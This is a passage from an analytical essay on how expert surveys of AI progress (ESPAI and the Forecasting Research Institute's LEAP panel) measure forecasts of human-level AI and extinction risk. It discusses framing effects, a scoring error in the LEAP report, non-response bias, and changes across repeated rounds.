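All four questions ask for percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute tried another format in a survey of college graduates, published with the XPT results in 2023. When respondents gave the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of LEAP's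 methods, cites these figures in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

This raises the worry that ESPAI's respondents write 5% when they mean something far smaller. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, because a researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001% would presumably round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they meant something tiny. If seeing other rare events lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI's effects should give lower numbers, but they give similar or slightly higher ones.

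The rounding argument is not convincing on its own, because the college graduates' median was also 5% when they answered in percentages. The argument from experience is also incomplete, because people who already worry about AI may think about it more. AI Impacts argues more convincingly that it knows of only one case of this result, and that nobody has shown the smaller answers are more reliable. The organisers changed the format and added examples at the same time, and the examples may have lowered the answers. Testing the two changes separately on AI researchers would show how far the problem applies to ESPAI.

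### A badly measured view, or no view

These wording effects have two possible explanations. Researchers may hold a view about when HLMI will arrive, which each question measures with some distortion. Averaging over several wordings could then bring the result closer to what they believe. Or most researchers may have no settled view and form an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In that case there is no underlying belief for the average to approach, and the result depends on which wordings the organisers happened to include. Adding a third question that drew answers as late as FAOL does would make the merged date years later, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

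Adamczewski notes that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say the experts disagree. He considers this a rather philosophical point and merges the wordings anyway, because he thinks a usable result requires it. He adds that anyone who objects to merging HLMI with FAOL should also object to merging the two answer formats, which the original analysts did in their published curves.

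The format effect has gone in the same direction in three surveys. This could be because the question distorts people's views in a constant way, or because people with no fixed view respond to the same cues in the same way. A more informative result is that only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. The rest probably don't have a date in mind that a better question could draw out, though they may still hold a vaguer view, such as "probably this century". A direct test would show the same people both wordings and ask them to reconcile their answers. If most of them settled on similar dates whichever wording they saw first, that would be evidence of a real view.

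AI Impacts has responded by keeping every wording in each new survey, so readers can see the effect and compare answers to the same wording over time. It also tests new questions by having people think aloud as they answer. Keeping every wording is better than choosing one, as most surveys do, and never learning how people would have answered the others. But a reader who sees only the headline chart for HLMI can't tell that it combines a group at 17 years with a group at 34. Grace and colleagues give those figures in the text and consider effects this large evidence that even the aggregate answers may be inaccurate.

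### Questions that a panel settles by vote

Some LEAP questions are also worded so that no outside fact can settle them. Two people looking at the same AI systems in 2030 could disagree about whether progress had been rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, therefore asks members to predict how the panel itself will later vote. The Institute can then score the forecasts against that vote and reward accuracy, but members are forecasting an opinion about AI as well as AI itself.

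In LEAP's first survey, the Institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days and develops new cures for cancer. The survey asked members to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of progress. The experts' average for the rapid scenario was 23%. In its report and an announcement in November 2025, the Institute presented this predicted share of panelists as the average expert seeing a "23% chance" of rapid progress.

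Bouchard raised two objections to this description. The first was that it left out the words "best matching", although a scenario can be the closest of three without fully coming true. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, accepted this objection and promised a revision. The second, more serious objection was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that she has a 55% chance of winning.

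An example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. The share she expects on average is

0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15% = 29%

The Institute scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is the probability-weighted average, 29%. Under absolute error, it would be 15%, because she thinks that outcome more likely than not. If another expert with the same opinion of the panel writes 23%, we can infer that she sees only about an 11% chance of rapid progress.

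The predicted share equals the probability only when the forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. Bouchard illustrated the puzzle with a volcano. Suppose volcanologists will all know by 2050 whether it has erupted, and a forecaster gives an eruption a 51% chance. Under squared error, the forecaster's best answer is that 51% of them will say it has erupted. An answer of 100% may seem more natural, but it would be heavily penalised if the volcano did not erupt. The Institute's original description would therefore have been right if the event were clear-cut and the forecasters had worked out the scoring rule, but neither condition is safe to assume for LEAP's scenarios.

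*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, is the most detailed account of the error. Titotal points out that the report contained a third version of the question. A footnote described the answers as probabilities that panelists would choose each scenario, which could mean the chance that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice. If a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the panel to choose it 90% of the time if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, the answer to this version is different again, at 36%.

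titotal argues that if the report's authors could confuse the three versions, respondents probably did too. The question was three and a half pages long, and the scenarios filled most of that space. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, said he had mistaken it for a question about which scenario would win the most votes. He had earlier told Bouchard to take the result seriously, but he largely withdrew that advice.

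The Institute corrected both the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world is closest to the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself, saying that it could not score the forecasts without a vote. Ezra Karger of the Institute added that a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful prediction of what his peers will say. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

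titotal replied about the stubborn member that one question can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who predicts a 50% share may think that rapid progress is as likely as not, or that panelists choose at random. A better survey would ask directly for the probability of each scenario, then add scorable questions about the panel's vote. The corrected sentence accurately describes what the Institute asked, but nobody can now find out how many respondents answered a different question. The 23% is therefore a poor estimate of how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

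LEAP's later question about AGI avoids part of this problem. Members estimate how likely a majority of the panel is to agree that AGI exists, so the median answer of 80% is a probability. The result of the vote will still depend on how members read the definition, and they already disagree about the present. Murphy mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had been reached by 2025, while Bouchard considered that scenario close to AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute gave two definitions of AGI in its summary of the results. In the main text, a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, while in a footnote it has to meet the higher bar of beating "the top human performance".

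### What summaries and citations leave out

A short summary can mislead even when its numbers are all correct. In February 2026 the Institute published LEAP's forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's test of how accurately AI systems predict events. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In a blog post, the Institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

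Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many of those who gave early dates did not think the result would mean much. The human score that AI systems must beat comes from a single exercise in 2024, and the systems now answer different questions, with a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many of those questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. The Institute also tests several systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one in fifty attempts would be about 64%.

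These reasons appear in the Institute's full report, and they change how the early dates can be interpreted. A forecaster can expect AI to pass a test soon because she thinks highly of AI or poorly of the test, and you can't tell which from her date alone. One superforecaster, however, warned that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to play down the milestone. Its complaint is also somewhat overstated, because the passage it quotes from the blog post includes the caveat that the achievement's significance "is debated", though the post doesn't explain what the debate is about. "Bullish" suggests confidence in AI's forecasting ability, which the question did not measure.

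Writers who cite a panel also choose which of its results to report. Adamczewski checked the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of works citing the 2023 ESPAI report. Eleven gave no numbers from it, one reported only the extinction risk, and one reported dates for two individual tasks. Of the remaining seven, six gave a date for HLMI but not FAOL, and one gave dates for both.

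Seven articles are a small sample, but the imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the six that gave one date had been equally likely to give either, the chance that all six would give the HLMI date would be 1 in 64. Part of the explanation may be innocent, since HLMI comes first in the report and more than twice as many people answered the question about it. Adamczewski worries that publishing two results lets readers choose the one that suits their preconceptions, which is one of his reasons for merging them into a single date. Most of these articles gave 2047 and didn't mention 2116, although Grace and colleagues give both dates in their abstract.

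## Surveys repeated with new respondents

Repeating a survey with the same wording should keep any distortion from the wording about the same. A change in the answers then means either that researchers have changed their minds or that different researchers are answering. ESPAI doesn't separate these two causes. AI Impacts has run it four times with almost identical questions, but it draws up a new list of authors for each round and doesn't follow earlier respondents.

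### Four dates for HLMI

| Round | Where the invited authors had published | Answers analysed | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | Years to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | Two conferences | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | Five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | Five conferences and a journal | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

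The 2024 respondents answered in December of that year, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The detailed figures for that round come second-hand from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. For the 2022 round, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and Sarma and colleagues both give 2060 instead of 2059, a difference too small to matter.

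Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Almost half of the fall came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over the following fourteen months, the expected date moved another five years earlier.

Sarma and colleagues say one strength of repeated surveys is that they can capture experts' reactions to major events, such as the release of the language model GPT-3. ESPAI was too infrequent to do this for GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Its HLMI date moved only two years between the 2016 and 2022 rounds. With no round in between, nobody can tell whether researchers ignored GPT-3 or whether its release reversed an earlier drift towards later dates.

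Only the HLMI date stayed nearly unchanged before 2022. The FAOL date moved more than 25 years later between 2016 and 2022, to 2164, and then came forward to 2116 in 2023 and later to 2098. Both dates have come forward since 2022, but the FAOL date moved much more between 2022 and 2023, by 48 years compared with about 13 for HLMI.

### What an unchanged date implies

Six years without HLMI are a small piece of evidence about when it will arrive, so a forecast date that stays at about 2060 over those years may not be as persistent as it looks.

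Suppose a researcher in 2016 thinks that HLMI has the same chance h of arriving in each year, as long as it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. If her median is 45 years away, then

(1 − h)⁴⁵ = 1/2, which gives h ≈ 1.5%

If a respondent in 2016 gave HLMI a 1.5% chance of arriving each year, her median was 45 years away, in 2061. If by 2022 she had learned only that HLMI had not yet arrived, she would still give each year a 1.5% chance, and her median would move to 2067. She would keep her median at 2061 only if she had come to expect faster progress. The actual median in the 2022 survey was 2059, eight years earlier than the 2067 benchmark. Under the same assumption of a constant yearly chance, the median waits in the four ESPAI rounds correspond to yearly chances of 1.5%, 1.9%, 2.8% and 3.8%.

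A constant yearly chance is only an assumption, and the benchmark depends on it. More generally, suppose a forecaster's old curve F gave a probability f to arrival before the new survey. Once that period has passed without an arrival, the updated chance of arrival by year t is

[F(t) − f] / (1 − f)

If HLMI has not arrived by 2022, a 2016 forecaster's new median is the year t at which F(t) = (1 + f)/2, where F(t) is the probability she gave in 2016 to arrival by year t, and f is its value for 2022. With a constant yearly chance of 1.5%, f is about 9%, so the new median is 2067, the year in which the old curve reaches 54%. Someone who was sure in 2016 that HLMI would arrive between 2051 and 2071 had f = 0, so with no other news she should have kept the same median.

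Disagreement within a panel moves the benchmark in the opposite direction. In the toy panel of Ana, Ben and Carla, the linear pool has a median of 2050. If nothing has arrived by 2038, the 40% probability that the pool gave to arrival by then is ruled out, and the new median is the year in which the old curve reached 70%, which is 2066. The median moves back sixteen years after only eight years without an arrival, because Ana's forecast has turned out to be wrong and Carla's now has more weight.

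The 2016 respondents' aggregate curve reached 10% after nine years, while a constant yearly chance with the same median would reach it after about seven. Assuming a constant yearly chance therefore fits the early part of their forecast fairly well, and 2067 can serve as a rough benchmark.

Measured this way, ESPAI's forecasts have moved towards earlier arrival all three times. Forecasters who make full use of the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would revise now. A long run of moves in one direction would therefore suggest that researchers react too slowly to news. Three moves are only weak evidence of this, since all three would match one time in four if either direction were equally likely each time.

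Extending the trend would also be a mistake, because it treats the speed at which opinions changed as the speed at which AI is improving. The expected wait shrank by 27 years over eight years, and extending that decline would put it at zero in about 2030.

### The two ends of the range

In 2016 the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, and in 2023, as Grace and colleagues report, it gave a 10% chance by 2027. Researchers had nevertheless become much less cautious about the near future, since the wait for a 10% chance fell from nine years to four. The 10% date moved later because the wait shortened by five years while seven years passed between the surveys. The wait for a 50% chance also roughly halved, from 45 years to 24, which was enough to move the 50% date 14 years earlier. The gap between the two dates narrowed from 36 years to 20.

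The late end of the forecast curve depends on respondents who doubt that HLMI will arrive at all. The 2023 curve reaches 80% only in 2110 and 90% later still, and those dates would barely move if other respondents gave earlier forecasts but the doubters did not. Portfolio gives only the 50% year for 2024, so it is unclear whether the doubters' forecasts were part of the latest change.

An older poll also asked about the 90% point, though it put a different question to different people. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran it in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They also used the term HLMI, but defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is easier to reach than ESPAI's HLMI, which has to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller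 and Bostrom asked by what year HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

If we placed Müller and Bostrom's 2040 at the start of the ESPAI series, researchers' estimates would seem to have moved 21 years later by 2016 and then shifted again. Much of that swing would come from differences in method. Müller and Bostrom took the median of the years that people named, while ESPAI's 2061 comes from a linear pool that also includes people who gave probabilities, and those people give later dates. A fairer comparison uses only the ESPAI respondents who named years. In 2023, their median waits were 5, 20 and 50 years.

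| Median answer | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| ESPAI 2023, respondents who named years | 2028 | 2043 | 2073 |

The 50% and 90% dates are almost the same, although the surveys are a decade apart. The later respondents were predicting a harder milestone, and ten years had passed without the easier one being reached. Both facts suggest they expected faster progress than the earlier group. The comparison is weak, though, because the two groups were so different.

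### A risk estimate that seems to double

ESPAI's risk figures appear even more persistent than its dates, at least until 2024. The table shows the median answer to each question about catastrophe, with a dash where Portfolio gives no separate figure.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If HLMI exists, will its long-run effect be extremely bad? | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Will AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | Not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |
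| Will human inability to control AI cause it? | Not asked | 10% | 10% | – |
| Will AI advances cause it within 100 years? | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | – |

AI Impacts first asked its general question about extinction or disempowerment in 2022. The only like-for-like change is on that question, from 5% in 2022 and 2023 to 10% in 2024. The 5% figure from 2016 does not belong in the same series because it comes from the question about extremely bad outcomes, which, unlike the general question, assumes that HLMI exists.

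Even that doubling overstates the change. The mean answer to the general question rose by about an eighth, from 16.2% in 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3% in 2024 (Portfolio).

Respondents again favour round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them give 10% or more. Across the three extinction questions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2024, compared with about 47% in 2023 when the questions are weighted by how many people received each. Sampling error alone would seldom produce this rise of four or five points, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, with about 2,700 answers in one round and 1,489 in the other. But the change is modest, and much smaller than people will imagine if they read that researchers' estimate of the risk has doubled.

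The same rounding can keep a median unchanged while opinions shift. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, the median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the share of respondents giving a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' summary of that round, to 38% in 2023. The unchanged median is therefore poor evidence that researchers' views of the risk held steady. A chart of the shares of respondents above several thresholds would be more useful than a chart of medians.

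Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved earlier by more than in any other interval, while the share of respondents who saw a substantial chance of an extremely bad outcome fell. This also makes it harder to argue that researchers grew more worried because they came to expect AI sooner.

### New opinions or new people

Results like these could have three causes. Individual researchers may have revised their views. The field may have gained people with different views and lost others, which changes its overall opinion without anyone changing their mind. Or the field's opinion may have stayed the same while a different part of it responded.

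Müller and Bostrom's poll shows how strongly the mix of respondents can affect the overall result. They contacted 549 people in four groups, and 170 answered. The largest group of respondents, 72 people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, gave 2040 as their median year for a 50% chance. The median was 2050 among the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers. On average, the conference group gave a 24% chance that the long-run effect would be an existential catastrophe, and the highly cited researchers gave 8%. The average across all respondents was 18%, but weighting the four groups equally would have given 14%. That difference is larger than the change in ESPAI's mean risk estimate between 2023 and 2024.

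ESPAI's pool of authors changed most between 2022 and 2023, when AI Impacts went from two conferences to six venues. Assuming a constant yearly chance of HLMI, the 2022 median implies about a 37% chance by 2047, and the 2023 respondents gave 50%. If authors from the original two conferences made up half of the 2023 sample and still averaged 37% because nobody had changed their mind, the newcomers must have averaged about 63%. A gap that wide is hard to believe, because one of the added venues, the conference ICLR, covers much the same field as the original two, and many researchers publish at all three. The expansion might account for a few years of the shift but probably not for most of it.

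The larger pool may have mattered more for risk. AI Impacts notes that answers about existential risk stayed similar when it expanded the pool. The medians did, but the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. Authors at the new venues might have been less worried than the others, or researchers in general might have become less worried. Splitting the 2023 answers by venue would help show which.

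The list of venues was the same in 2023 and 2024, so it can't explain the latest changes. The response rate is a bigger concern. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023, and 2,052 answered. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The removals don't make the response rate worse than it looks, because a similar share of those who never answered were presumably also invited by mistake. But about nine in ten of the people it meant to survey didn't answer.

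If respondents put the risk at 18.3% on average and the nine tenths who did not respond would have said 10%, the average for the whole group would be about 11%. Who responds can greatly affect the average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed a Harvard audience who had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Their mean estimate before the event, on a version of ESPAI's general question, was 50.5%. The wording was slightly different and the survey took place more than two years after ESPAI's, but the paper also attributes much of the gap to self-selection.

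A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected a similar problem in ESPAI, on a smaller scale. The commenter argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about risk and so may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered it differently from those who did.

AI Impacts has several replies to the concern that its surveys attracted people already worried about AI risk. Only about 15% of the people who looked at the 2023 questions left without answering any, and they could have seen at most three pages, of which only the third mentions extinction. In 2022 the organisers sent invitations with different combinations of logos, some from institutes known for work on AI risk, and each combination drew a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. The most persuasive reply is that the 2023 respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social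 effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. These people had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about AI risk, so activists can't be the source of the 5%.

This doesn't show that the people who ignored the invitation would have given the same answers, since someone who has thought little about the subject but spends fifteen minutes on the survey may differ from someone who deletes the email. In 2024, AI Impacts offered a link where people who declined the survey could explain why, but only twelve did. Two of them said one of their reasons was to prevent the effects they expected such research to have, such as support for slowing AI down.

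The organisers could also compare respondents with non-respondents on some visible traits. In 2023, women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They were about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate has little effect on the total. If their average risk estimate had been ten percentage points lower than men's, correcting for it would lower the overall figure by about a third of a point. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, expected HLMI sooner and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for their lower response rate would move the survey's HLMI forecasts earlier and raise its risk estimates.

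These checks concern the level of the answers in a single round. A trend can be misleading if the bias changes between rounds. If worried researchers had always been twice as likely to respond, every ESPAI round would overstate the field's concern, but the direction of change between rounds would still be right. However, the response rate fell from 15% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, and the bias may have changed if the people who dropped out were not typical.

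A small difference in response rates could produce the whole change in the risk figures without any change in opinion. Suppose that in both years 47% of the invited researchers would have given at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment. If this group was as likely to respond as the others in 2023, it would have made up 47% of respondents. If 10.9% of the group and 9.3% of the others responded in 2024, its share would have risen to 51%.

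If more anxious people had answered in 2024, other worries should have grown too, but they didn't. Grace and colleagues found that 86% of respondents in 2023 thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% thought the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The 2024 figures in Portfolio are 83% and 77%. A general influx of worried people is therefore unlikely, though a smaller influx of people concerned specifically with losing control of AI remains possible. Respondents also said which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. We would expect that rise if people worried about losing control had become more common, either in the field or only in the sample.

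A change in who responded is less likely to explain the shift in the HLMI date. The 2023 survey gave a 20% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives about 41% by 2042. The 2024 respondents gave 50% by that year. A nine-point rise in the average probability requires a much larger difference in response rates than a four-point rise in the share above a threshold. If opinions had not changed, people with early dates would have to have become considerably more willing to answer, and there is no particular reason to think they did.

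The survey probably misses some people who expect HLMI early. Portfolio reports that the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues ESPAI recruits from. If their staff expect HLMI sooner than academics do, ESPAI's dates are too late by a growing margin, and the fall from 45 years to 18 understates the change in the field as a whole. The evidence that they do is mixed. The heads of the leading companies predict much faster progress than the typical LEAP expert, but Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between industry staff and the other professions on their panel.

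These surveys can't measure turnover. AI research grew greatly between 2016 and 2024, and many of the people who answered in 2024 would have been students, or in other fields, when the series began. Some may have entered AI because ChatGPT impressed them. Their arrival makes the average date earlier, which is a real change in what the field believes, but it doesn't mean that experienced researchers changed their minds because of new evidence. Finding out whether they did requires surveying the same people again, as a 2019 survey did with some of the 2016 respondents.

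## Panels that ask the same people again

When the same people answer a question twice, newcomers can't move the average, because there are none. Subtracting each person's first answer from the second gives that person's change. The result is also more precise than a comparison of two separate samples. If answers vary between people with a standard deviation of σ, and each person's two answers have a correlation of r, the average change among n people has a standard error of

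σ × √[2(1 − r) / n]

With two separate samples of n people, the correlation r between the two rounds of answers is 0. If a panel asks the same people twice and r = 0.8, it can measure the change in the average forecast just as precisely with a fifth as many people. This is because subtracting each person's first answer from their second removes lasting differences between people who predict early dates and those who predict late ones.

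The most obvious problem with panels is that members drop out. If Carla left the toy panel, the median of the linear pool would move from 2050 to about 2037 without Ana or Ben changing their minds. Analysts can avoid this by comparing only people who answered both times, but those who stay may revise their views differently from those who leave. Another option is to keep absent members in the calculation by estimating their missing forecasts, as *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) does for surveys of inflation forecasters. It finds that how analysts handle entry, exit and missing answers can materially affect the results, though simple pooling may be adequate when few members come and go.

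Memory is harder to correct for. A member who remembers writing 2050 may write it again to save effort or to avoid looking inconsistent, which makes opinions seem more persistent than they are. Being on the panel may also change members' views, since someone who answers questions about AI every month probably reads more about it than their colleagues do. An organiser could measure the effect of memory by showing a random half of the panel their earlier answers, and the effect of membership by asking a fresh sample the same question at the same time.

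### The researchers recontacted in 2019

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample and a panel in 2019 and published the results in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They wrote to 2,652 authors from two machine learning conferences, 289 of whom gave usable forecasts of HLMI. They also wrote to all 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave answers that the researchers could match to their earlier ones.

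| Chance of HLMI | All 2016 respondents | New respondents, 2019 | Recontacted group, 2016 | Recontacted group, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 | 2042 |
| 50% | 2058 | 2060 | 2062 | 2076 |
| 90% | 2106 | 2107 | 2105 | 2134 |

(The 2016 date is 2058 here, not the published 2061, because Zhang and colleagues re-analysed the old answers with their own method.)

The new respondents' curve is so close to the 2016 curve that chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.60). But the new respondents were forecasting something easier. Their definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while the 2016 definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If opinion had stayed the same, the new respondents should have given earlier dates. Either researchers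 had become somewhat less optimistic or they paid little attention to the definition.

The recontacted group saw the 2016 definition of HLMI again, and the date by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving was 14 years later than in their 2016 answers. The passage of time alone can't explain this, because their 2016 curve put the chance of HLMI arriving by 2025 below 1%.

Zhang and colleagues used randomisation tests to check whether chance could explain the shift. They randomly reassigned the labels "2016" and "2019" many times and counted how often the gap between the two curves was at least as large as the real one. They measured the gap in two ways. The area between the curves up to 2080 was 6.5 years (p = 0.10). The greatest vertical distance was 18.7 percentage points, in 2075 (p = 0.11, or 0.06 when testing for a gap in one direction only). None of these p-values is below the usual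 threshold of 0.05.

This is weak evidence of persistence, because 49 people are too few to detect even a large change reliably. By a rough calculation, the researchers would have needed about 140 matched people for an 80% chance of a significant result if the true shift were as large as the one they measured.

The two answer formats also gave different results. The table shows the recontacted group's median answers.

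| Question | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years (22 people) | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance (27 people) | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |

Those who gave probabilities cut them by half or more. If their views had stayed the same, their probabilities should have risen slightly, because "within 20 years" meant 2036 in the first survey and 2039 in the second. A test that ranks the individual changes by size gives p = 0.026 for this format and 0.86 for the other. A cautious correction for running two tests doubles the smaller figure to 0.051. The evidence that these researchers changed their minds comes almost entirely from the 22 people who gave probabilities.

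Sarma and colleagues ask whether the later fall in ESPAI's date reflects real updating or a long-standing tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away. Someone who names the same wait in every survey moves the date one year later each year. For the 27 who named years, the waits in the table are longer than 25 years for a 50% chance, but they changed little over the three years, as they would if people were repeating a habitual answer. They would also change little if people had a considered belief that the yearly chance of AGI is constant, so we can't tell from these answers whether they reflect habit or considered belief.

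Drop-out made the forecasts later, because the people who stayed had given 2062 in 2016, compared with 2058 for everyone. Comparing all the 2016 respondents with those who remained in 2019 would therefore have shown a shift of 18 years, four of them due to drop-out. This may be partly because researchers who were undergraduates in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner, and they made up 14% of those who replied in 2019 but 29% of those who didn't. Matching each person's answers across the two surveys removes these four years, but it can't show whether people who had come to expect HLMI sooner were less willing to reply.

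On other questions, the recontacted group gave no clear sign of a change. When asked how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity in the long run, on a scale from −2 to 2, 68 of them moved by an average of −0.006 points, with a standard error of 0.092. On narrower milestones, new respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18. For example, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, while the 2016 respondents had said 2059. Their dates were earlier even though the 2019 question was stricter, asking when AI would publicly achieve each milestone instead of when a leading laboratory could. Among recontacted people who named years, the dates moved later (p = 0.04), which the stricter wording may explain. The survey therefore gives good evidence that the 2019 sample expected faster progress on specific tasks, but no evidence that individual researchers had changed their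 minds in that direction.

### LEAP's first repeated question

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a LEAP question for the first time in April and May 2026. The question, which members first answered in the summer of 2025, asks how large AI's effect on society will be in 2040. Members spread their probability over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is for the century (electricity), level 9 for the millennium (agriculture) and level 10 for the epoch (the rise of humans). A member's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probabilities that member assigned.

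| Group | Mean expected level, summer 2025 | Mean expected level, April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute matched 264 experts and superforecasters across the two waves, about two thirds of the roughly 400 who took part in LEAP's first three waves. This is a much larger share than the 14% whom Zhang and colleagues could match. The institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

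The rise among experts is probably not due to chance. If individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, and 26% of them exceed one point in either direction, their standard deviation is about 0.9. Even if only half of the 264 were experts, the standard error of their average change would be about 0.08, and a rise of 0.20 would be two and a half times that.

The change is still modest. In 2025, the average expert gave level 9 or above a 32% chance, according to Murphy and colleagues, and in 2026 a 35% chance. These two figures include people who answered only once. More of the movement was towards level 8. The share of matched experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice changed from "decade" to "century".

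The 74% can include members who changed their view. Someone who moved from 7.5 to 8.4 counts as having stayed, although one point on the scale is the distance between credit cards and electricity.

### Steady averages, changing minds

Suppose Ana reads a pessimistic article about AI progress and adopts Carla's forecast of 2050 to 2130, while Carla sees an impressive demonstration and adopts Ana's forecast of 2030 to 2038. The interquartile range, the linear pool and the average of the medians all stay the same, although two of the three panelists have changed their forecasts. Researchers who didn't link each person's answers across rounds would wrongly conclude that the panelists' views had persisted.

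The shifts in LEAP were milder. At least a quarter of participants moved more than a point, which is five times the average change among experts, but many of these moves cancelled each other out. If the percentages apply to the 264 matched members, about 40 moved up that much and 29 moved down. If large moves were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four. The average therefore probably rose more because of many small upward moves than because of a few large ones.

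Members whose answers moved in opposite directions may have read the same news differently, or they may just have answered inconsistently. A person who spreads probability over several levels won't give the same percentages nine months later, even if their opinion hasn't changed. Anyone whose first answer happened to be unusually high will also tend to give a lower one next time, which looks like a change of mind.

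Sarma and colleagues suggest that a panel like LEAP may help separate real updating from noise and identify the experts who respond best to evidence. Two answers per person aren't enough for this, but three would help. Suppose each answer is a fixed belief plus an independent random error with variance v. The second error is added in the change from the first answer to the second and subtracted in the change from the second to the third, so the two changes have a covariance of −v. People whose answers rise in one interval will therefore tend to give lower answers in the next. Lasting changes of mind don't produce this pattern, so the size of the reversals gives an estimate of the noise.

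LEAP's summaries give no sign of a third round of answers so far. The Forecasting Research Institute mentions no repeated question in its summary of the ninth wave, on AI's risks, or in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), its summary of the tenth wave, which ran until July 7, 2026.

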